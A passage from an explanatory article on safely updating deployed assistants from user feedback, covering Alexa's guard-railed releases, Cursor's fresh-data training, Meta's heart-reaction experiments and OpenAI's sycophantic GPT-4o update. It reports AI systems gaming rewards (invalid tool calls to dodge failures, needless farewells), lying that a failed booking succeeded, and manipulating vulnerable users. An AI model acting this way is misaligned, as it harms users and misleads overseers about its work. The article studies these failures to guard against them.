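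The method also allows the logging policy to change as it learns, so a company can combine records from successive versions if it stores each version's propensities and each version meets the coverage condition. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) extends the approach to finding the best of several candidate policies from such a log.

The interval still holds if users' requests drift over time, provided the causes are unrelated to the assistant's earlier actions, as with a rise in tax questions each spring. If months of flattery change what people ask or how they click, the interval no longer shows what would have happened under a different series of replies. A company that retrains on its users' reactions may well cause this kind of drift.

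### Weekly updates to Alexa

Amazon tested many of these ideas together on its voice assistant Alexa. For each spoken request, the system chooses how to interpret the words and which skill, such as shopping or music, should handle them. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that learns this choice from logged satisfaction. It learned, for example, to send "get some cheeto puffs" to shopping instead of to a question-answering skill. The reward combines explicit and implicit feedback with the predictions of machine learning models, so it partly depends on guesses about how users felt.

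Each update involves two models. The learning model maximises the inverse propensity estimate of the reward. The copying model learns to reproduce the logged choices. The developers then mix the two separately for each intent, meaning the kind of request the system has recognised:

1. Measure how often the learning model replicates the current policy on requests with that intent. Call this rate κ.
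2. Set a minimum replication rate κ̃ for the intent.
3. If κ is below κ̃, send a randomly chosen share of the requests to the copying model:

$$\frac{\tilde\kappa-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

If the learning model replicates 80% of choices and the minimum is 90%, half of the requests go to the copying model. If the copy is perfect, the mixture then replicates 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of choices. On the three-style log with the same minimum, the method would mix "always C" with the old policy and raise flattery from 1% of replies to 11%.

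The copying model also determines whether the reference stays fixed. Kachuee and colleagues designed the system to retrain the learning model daily, for instance, and the copying model weekly. The copying model gradually picks up the learning model's changes, so the limits shift with the policy.

Before a release, the system uses the log to calculate the estimated reward, mean importance weight, replication rate and exploration rate for each type of request. Experts set limits, known as guard-rails, on these figures. If a candidate policy violates one, the system stops the release and a person investigates. Otherwise the new policy goes live automatically, without a lengthy A/B test. The developers keep measuring it after release, because clipped weights and poor coverage can make the pre-release estimates wrong.

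#### Four releases

The experiment involved about 6 million customers and four successive policies, one per week. A control group kept the original policy, and the minimum replication rate was 90% for every intent. The table shows percentages estimated from the logs before release. Exploration here means choosing an option other than the one with the highest score.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
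|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 93.37 | 93.41 | 93.88 | 93.75 |
| Replication of the original policy | 98.06 | 98.01 | 97.75 | 97.71 |
| Exploration | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The live reward generally rose relative to the control group. The estimates differed from the live rewards in absolute terms but had a correlation of 0.89 with them. This suggests the estimates are more useful for comparing versions than for checking whether a version meets an absolute minimum. If the correlation was computed from only these four policies, it is weak evidence, because four pairs of unrelated numbers have a correlation at least this high about one time in 18.

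The estimates predicted that the fourth policy would be worse than the third. The guard-rails were designed to tolerate a decline of that size, so the release went ahead, and the live reward fell as predicted. A single drop of 0.13 points matters little, especially since the fourth policy's estimate was still higher than those of the first two. But the same drop every week for a year would add up to almost 7 points, and a guard-rail that compares each policy only with the previous one would allow every drop.

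Exploration halved over the four weeks. Kachuee and colleagues suggest that the model may have become more confident. Each live result is an average over about 40 million requests. In that many requests, the second policy would pick something other than its top choice about 112,000 times, and the fourth would do so about 52,000 times. Having fewer records of the alternatives makes the next off-policy estimates less certain.

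The test provides little evidence about long-term drift because the developers kept the copying model fixed throughout, giving the policy a stable reference that it would lack in normal operation. An earlier trial lasted 49 days and included seven updates of the learning model and two of the copying model. Users' dissatisfaction fell consistently, but deployment problems disrupted the schedule, and two updates of the copying model are too few to show what would happen after dozens.

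### Building the limits into training

The mixture has a weakness: it chooses at random which requests the learning model may handle. That model was trained as if it could change everything, so the mixture doesn't save the permitted changes for the requests where they would help most. In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee and Lee (2022) therefore include the limits in the training objective. For a request *x* in domain *k*, such as shopping, with replication rate *R*(*x*), they minimise the average of

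$$-r\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}+e^{u_k}\max\{0,\,c_k^{\min}-R(x)\}+e^{v_k}\max\{0,\,R(x)-c_k^{\max}\}$$

The first term is the inverse propensity objective with its sign reversed. The second term penalises the policy for changing too much, and the third penalises it for changing too little. In one configuration, the policy had to replicate at least 99% of choices in shopping, home automation and notifications, but between 90% and 97% in music, where the developers wanted it to try alternatives.

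The numbers *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ set the strength of the penalties. During training, the algorithm makes a trial update to a copy of the model, measures on other records how far the updated copy still breaks the limits, and adjusts *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ accordingly. This takes two to three times as much computation as training without limits.

In offline tests, a 99% minimum for all domains removed 76% of the violations that occurred without limits. It also lowered the estimated reward from 89.45% to 88.94%.

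Kachuee and Lee then compared the two methods in live tests with about 6 million customers, aiming for 99% replication in both.

| Method | Change in reward | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with a copying model | −0.01% (not significant) | 98.13% |
| Limits built into training | +0.19% (significant) | 99.11% |

The second policy changed fewer decisions and gained more from them, which would be expected if training had found better uses for the permitted changes. The mixture missed its target, possibly because its copying model was imperfect. But the two tests ran in different weeks, each with its own control group, so the week may explain part of the difference. Each test also covered only one update. A company that repeated the constrained update every week, using the latest policy as the reference each time, would still face the accumulation described above.

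### Incidents that averages miss

Limits for each domain can still miss problems in a small group of requests within a domain. Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues (2023) note in *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* that every update of Alexa's routing could break something for a few users even when average performance improved, and that this risk grew in proportion to the frequency of automatic updates. When a customer reported such a fault, engineers wrote a rule that took the affected requests away from the learned policy. But some rules depended on the policy's output, so a later update could bring the fault back.

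Ahuja and colleagues therefore built a release check from individual incidents. They collected about 50 examples from 10 to 15 reported faults. Each example showed either a choice the policy must not repeat or the choice the customer wanted. For each one, the system calculates the probability *C* that the new policy would get it wrong and the probability *Q* that the request would reach the policy instead of a hand-written rule. The probability that both happen is at least *C* + *Q* − 1. If *C* is 99% and *Q* is 5%, this lower bound is 4%, because a rule would almost always handle the request. If both are 99%, the bound is 98%. If the bound exceeds a set threshold, the new policy fails the check, and engineers have to update the rule.

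They also added the examples to the training data, each with the highest or lowest possible reward. This corrected 70% of the training examples that had previously failed, and the new policy handled all the held-back examples. In a live test, the average reward was 87.80%, compared with 87.81% for the old method, so the corrections had no noticeable effect on other requests.

Fifty examples would hardly affect an average over the 90 million records in the dataset, so a separate check is useful. But this check can only prevent faults that somebody has already reported. Experts have to select the examples, and Ahuja and colleagues found it difficult to decide when an old one no longer mattered.

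A release check can also use a model that predicts user reactions. Han and colleagues used one that predicts heart reactions to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. They found a correlation of 0.95 between these scores and the changes in hearts in live tests, and suggest blocking any version whose score falls. They recommend also checking helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score mainly captures a positive tone. But none of the ten versions had been trained to raise the score. If a company trains on the score it also uses for release checks, a version can pass by exploiting errors in the score.

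### Cursor's fresh data

Cursor takes a different approach to the problem of old logs. Instead of correcting them with importance weights, it releases a new version, collects reactions to it within hours and trains on those. (SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as reported in The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and the editor is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

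The training method follows the gradient of the policy's value:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the average is over actions that the current policy takes. Every importance weight is 1 if the records come from the current version. Records from an older version would need other importance weights, which become extreme for long pieces of code. After each training step, the existing records belong to the previous version, so the company needs new ones.

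Cursor first used this method in 2025 for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Programmers benefited mostly from seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

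In 2026, Cursor applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model. It releases the new version only if performance on a set of test tasks has not declined significantly. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh data the reward is noisy and training needs large batches, and that older data would raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

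In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. The faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. The first two measures are also close to the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are a weak check for faults in the reward.

Fresh data removes the error that comes from evaluating one policy on another's log. It doesn't provide an estimate of a version's value before release, so users are the first to test it outside the benchmark. One release every five hours could add up to about 1,750 a year. Keeping the total risk over a year at 5% would limit each release to a risk of about 0.003%, and no log from a few hours of use would support such a guarantee for small gains. Cursor can replace a bad version within hours if somebody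 notices the problem.

The method also relies on quick user feedback. Users of Composer typically respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours. Feedback would then be rarer, though probably clearer because the user judges a finished result. Feedback that arrives after the next release would again be about an old version. Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which step led to the reward. Cursor describes this problem for the later Composer 2.5, whose training tasks can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

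### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Composer learned at least two ways to raise its reward without helping users. One exploited missing data. The model has to make a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded all examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the negative reward.

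A model can raise its average reward by breaking off hard tasks with invalid calls if those examples are discarded. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A model that attempts everything solves 55% of tasks and has an average reward of 0.1. If it breaks off every hard task, it solves only 45%, but the remaining examples have an average reward of 0.8, so the worse model scores much higher. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as failures.

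The other was the habit of asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask more questions never reversed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who need working code will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". Training on real use also removes one source of cheating. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognise an artificial environment and try tricks there that they wouldn't use in production.

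Cursor's own examples give the broader claim only limited support. Separate monitoring, not the reward, revealed the excess of questions. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but the training process had discarded those examples. Jackson and colleagues also write that increasing the reward improves the model "by definition" if the reward truly captures what users want. Reward hacking occurs when that condition fails.

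Meta's experience is stronger evidence against the claim. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on predicted heart reactions and tested them with real users. The version with the highest weight got 28% more hearts than the one with none. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.7%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users often send a heart when they say goodbye, so the model had learned to say goodbye. Its helpfulness score, from a separate model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16%. The researchers found the farewells by reading conversations. An A/B test that counted hearts would have selected this version. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had also looked good in live tests.

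The farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that ratio also held after release, the 2.1-percentage-point increase in farewells would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from other changes, most visibly a more cheerful tone. A developer who removed every needless "bye" would keep most of the gain in hearts and still not know whether the cheerful replies were better.

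Whether users expose a trick probably depends on whether it gets in their way and whether they can detect it. A programmer soon notices when code doesn't run, but someone who receives poor advice that sounds pleasant may never find out, so their thumbs-up won't reveal the problem.

Developers can search for such tricks without waiting for complaints. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing using a reward model of people's preferences. The reward kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. In their method, Dynalize, a language model regularly reads samples of the replies during training and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model applies the penalties to every reply. Some of these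 habits spread to most replies when training used no penalties. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and led to better results on the outside benchmarks.

This resembles how Cursor's developers patched their reward each time they found a problem, but it happens during training, before users see the model. It still depends on the reviewing model identifying a habit as bad, and a reviewing model that rates a cheerful tone as highly as users do would not write a penalty for it.

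## Updates that users reward and that harm them

Off-policy evaluation and safe policy improvement can show that an update probably won't lower the recorded reward. They can't show that it will be good for users. The argument for worrying about this runs as follows:

1. The guarantees concern recorded reward.
2. Recorded reward can rise while users end up worse off.
3. Training for recorded reward tends to find the replies for which this happens.
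4. An update can therefore pass every statistical test and still harm users.

The first premise follows from how the methods define value. Let *U* be the average benefit to users, on the same scale as the recorded reward, and let *G* = *V* − *U* be the amount by which the reward overstates that benefit. Then

$$U(\pi_{\text{new}})-U(\pi_b)=\big[V(\pi_{\text{new}})-V(\pi_b)\big]-\big[G(\pi_{\text{new}})-G(\pi_b)\big]$$

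The tests put a lower bound on only the first bracket. Suppose flattery's thumbs-up rate of 8% overstates its benefit by 4 percentage points, while the rates for the other two styles are accurate. Switching to "always C" then raises *V* by 0.029 and lowers *U* by 0.011. As the deployment test showed, a longer log would make this switch easier to certify. Limits on total variation are an exception to the first premise because they also cap the change in unrecorded outcomes.

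The second and third premises are claims about what users reward and what training does, so they need evidence.

### Do users reward conversations that harm them?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to defer to the assistant on moral judgments, or lead them to let it make personal decisions for them. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

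The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, still had above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's scripts or adopted its judgments, and these conversations often contained signs of regret. One user who had sent a message drafted by the assistant wrote "it wasn't me". Ratings therefore seem to fall when users notice the harm, which people who have adopted a false belief usually don't.

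This evidence is observational. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and we don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who come for reassurance may also give higher ratings in general. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know which choice is worse. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% would otherwise have chosen the inferior option, a fivefold rise in the odds would raise that share to about 56%. A company that trained on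 those ratings would have had little reason to change the advisers.

The star ratings at eBay were almost unrelated to quality, so training on them mostly wasted effort. Errors that consistently favour one kind of reply are worse, because they can train the assistant to give more replies of that kind.

### How training amplifies what users reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when training with a KL penalty makes an undesirable behaviour more common. Let *g* be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The formula for the optimal policy under a penalty with weight β then gives

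$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(g=1)-\Pr_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. If a share *p* of the reference policy's replies show the behaviour, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the average of exp(*r*/β) among those replies and the average among the rest. In the three-style log with the penalty set at β = 0.01, those averages are about 2,981 for flattery and 172 for the other styles, and the denominator is about 200. Flattery's share therefore rises by 0.0099 × 2,809/200 = 0.14, from 1% to 15% of replies.

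With a strong penalty, the behaviour spreads if it earns more reward on average than the alternatives. A stronger penalty makes the increase smaller but doesn't turn it into a decrease. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also keeps the increase small if the model almost never agrees with a false belief, whatever the user thinks, because training then has hardly anything to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then measured the rewards given to replies that agree with a user's false belief. Rewards that favoured agreement were common, and they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

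Other aims in a reward can offset the effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of people's preferences that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful deference, drew up to 32 replies to each, and kept the reply the model scored highest. This selection did not substantially change the share of harmful replies. The third premise therefore holds for some rewards but not others. Raw thumbs-up seem riskier than a reward that also reflects other aims, though a reward that is neutral about harmful deference will not reduce it.

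### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, including memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The case therefore doesn't show what thumbs data would have done alone.

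It does show how an update like this gets released. The offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI's live tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

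*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that users preferred the version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

Better off-policy evaluation would not have helped, because a perfect estimate of users' ratings would have matched the result of the live test, and both would have supported release.

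OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* reported that the company was improving its measures of long-term usefulness and had changed how it used feedback, but did not describe the change. The company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. If the employees' account is right, daily return would have counted in favour of HH.

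Meta's developers have been more specific. Nie and colleagues concluded that models predicting user signals are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and react to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
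- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
- Satisfaction with earlier replies affects the score of the latest one.

Meta now uses two of these predictors, for thumbs-up and for continued conversation, only to help choose training examples.

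### Meta's heart reactions

Meta also measured the trade-off in its experiment with predicted hearts, which taught its chatbot to say needless goodbyes. Users send a heart in response to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because new users who sent more hearts were more likely to be active a week later. They tested three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three were also trained with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and with a KL penalty.

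| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The 28% increase has a 95% interval of about 19% to 37% and amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies. The interval for the middle version is about 1% to 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

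The reported 4% and 16% drops in helpfulness are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the score follows the Bradley–Terry model, a drop of 0.25 means an expert would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The training method repeatedly drew four replies and kept the one with the highest score, which could spread a habit quickly. If we applied it to the three-style assistant with a score that ranks flattery first, a flattering reply would win whenever at least one of the four was flattering. Flattery would rise from 1% of all replies to 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of the selected ones. If the model learned to reproduce that share exactly, three more rounds would bring flattery to 15%, 47% and 92%. Meta's KL penalty and other rewards would slow this growth.

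The experiment is good evidence that recorded reward can rise while another measure of quality falls, but weaker evidence of harm. Experts' judgments influenced the helpfulness score, and Han and colleagues argue that experts may not share ordinary users' priorities. Someone who wants cheerful company may be right to prefer the new version. The needless farewells are a clearer fault because they ended conversations users had not finished.

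### Why a high correlation doesn't validate a reward

The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and live hearts came from versions that had not been trained to raise the score. It is therefore much weaker support for using the score as a training target than for using it to forecast hearts for similar versions.

Suppose an assistant's thumbs-up rate is 4%, plus 2 percentage points times the share of replies that are helpful, plus 3 percentage points times the share that flatter. Ten versions each flatter in 1% of replies and are helpful in between 50% and 90%. Their thumbs-up rates range from 5.03% to 5.83% and correlate perfectly with helpfulness. A new version, trained to get more thumbs-up, is helpful in 40% of replies and flatters in 80%. It is the least helpful version but has the highest thumbs-up rate, 7.2%. The ratings of the ten earlier versions could not have revealed this problem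 because those versions all flattered equally often.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A substitute reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that substitute produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short commutes under ordinary driving, but a policy trained to raise average speed earned a lower true reward than typical human drivers.

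In Meta's case, the score still predicted hearts fairly well after training. It rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% in live use, and both live intervals include the predicted figure. The problem was the link between hearts and helpfulness, which the correlation of 0.95 didn't measure.

A reward model can also mispredict how users will respond to an update. For the twelfth generation of Meta's social chat model, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning and keep such rates below 65%. The live test caught this failure because it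 measured engagement directly, but it would not catch an update that increased engagement while harming users.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues that training directly on users' signals reduces the risk of reward hacking, because these signals reflect real preferences and a learned reward model may not. In live tests, direct signals raised watch time by 0.61%, and a reward model raised it by 0.54%. Training on direct signals avoids the reward model's errors, but the signals themselves depended on how long people watched, so longer watch time can't show whether viewers were better off.

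### Manipulating the few who reward it

An update can also harm a small group while treating everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, over several rounds on positive and negative feedback from other language models that simulated users.

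In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for doing so. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave the assistant lower ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior.

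The researchers then made only some of the therapy chatbot's users vulnerable. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their messages and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging replies and 10% of honest ones, while other users give one to 10% of encouraging replies and 60% of honest ones. An honest policy gets a thumbs-up on 59.0% of its replies, and a policy that encourages everyone gets one on 11.6%. A policy that encourages only the vulnerable users gets one on 60.6%. With enough records, switching from the honest policy to this one would pass a deployment test.

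#### Attempts to prevent it

Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was.

The team also had a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The four versions of this filter they tried often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the therapy setting, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. This is harder to detect because the user never finds a booking missing.

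Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's.

#### How far the result generalises

All the users in the study were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback is unrealistic. The vulnerable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible, although the results held when the researchers left out this hint. The simulations show that training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users would reward it. The researchers cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

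The later paper *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the therapy, advice and political settings with vulnerable simulated users, and trains the model on its own fresh replies. It finds that whether safety training increases or reduces the harm depends on the design of the environment. This fits the mixed results of the earlier safeguards.

Jiang and colleagues studied targeting with a different cause by telling customer-service assistants to promote an option that they would not otherwise recommend. Of 15 models, 12 used a customer's distress or shortage of money as an argument for the option. Among nine open models with an openly stated goal, the rate of such exploitation was 6.7 percentage points higher when customers mentioned distress than when they said they were calm. Mentioning tight finances raised the rate by 10.4 points. GPT-6.1-sol almost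 never promoted the option. The study didn't train models on feedback, so it isn't a replication, but it shows that many current models can recognise a vulnerable customer and use the vulnerability when they have a reason to.

### What other safeguards would have caught

A company can respond to the argument by adding safeguards that don't depend on the recorded reactions.

#### Separate rewards for safety and helpfulness

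Helpfulness fell even though Meta had a separate reward for it. Each reward scored replies only to its own set of prompts, so a needless farewell in reply to a heart prompt did not directly lower the helpfulness reward. If Meta had used the same helpfulness score as a release check and allowed no decline, the check would have blocked both heart-trained versions. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, which should prevent the farewells while still permitting a warmer tone.

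A company can also penalise a specific fault. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change in reward that stops sycophancy from increasing. In the three-style log with a KL penalty of 0.01, the company would subtract 0.0285 from flattery's reward of 0.08. The resulting policy gives 78% direct replies, 21% clarifying questions and 1% flattery, compared with 67%, 18% and 15% without the subtraction. It keeps the gain from clarifying questions without increasing flattery. A penalty like this might well have prevented OpenAI's problem, but a company has to identify a fault and be able to measure it before it can penalise it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the update but had no release test for it.

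#### Delayed outcomes

Measuring later would expose the false booking as soon as the user tried to travel, and would catch some of the bad messages that Claude's users regretted sending. It would probably miss false beliefs, since most users who adopted them continued to believe them. The choice of measurement matters more than the delay. Neither company would have found its problem by waiting for users to come back, because return visits favoured HH and hearts correlated with staying active. Whether the advice worked would be a more informative measure, though slower and harder to collect.

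#### Checks by subgroup

A subgroup check would miss the targeted manipulation if it used the same ratings. In the calculation above, the thumbs-up rate of vulnerable users rises from 10% to 90%, so they would appear to benefit most. The company needs a separate measure of harm for that group and enough of the group's conversations to apply it to. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of users. Meta's breakdown by use showed that reviewers should look at relationship support and companionship first, though it didn't reveal harm in itself.

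#### Expert vetoes

Expert testers noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or flaws in personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and live tests look good. Reading conversations was enough to reveal the farewells from Meta's model, but experts who read a random sample could easily miss manipulation that affects 2% of users. Some testers should therefore pose as people who are lonely, distressed or easily led.

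Language models are less reliable substitutes. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models judged whether a sales reply exploited a customer's situation, and none averaged above 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained for the task reached 79% but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

#### Limits on movement

Meta's KL penalty did not stop farewells from becoming four times as common. If the new version had been required to replicate 99% of the old one's behaviour, the share of replies containing "bye" could have risen from 0.7% to at most 1.7%. But such a strict limit is impractical for whole texts.

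Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train for the worst case among all rewards that have a given correlation with the true one. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that limited how far the policy could change while relying on a single proxy reward. To choose the correlation, a company would still need some independent measurement of what is good for users.

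As in the chest-pain example, a limit averaged over all users could fail to prevent the therapy chatbot's manipulation. Requiring an average replication rate of 98% would permit the targeted policy in full. If the old version never gave harmful encouragement, requiring a rate of 99% for every user would hold such encouragement to at most 1% of replies to the vulnerable group. The same requirement would slow any improvement in how the assistant helps that group.
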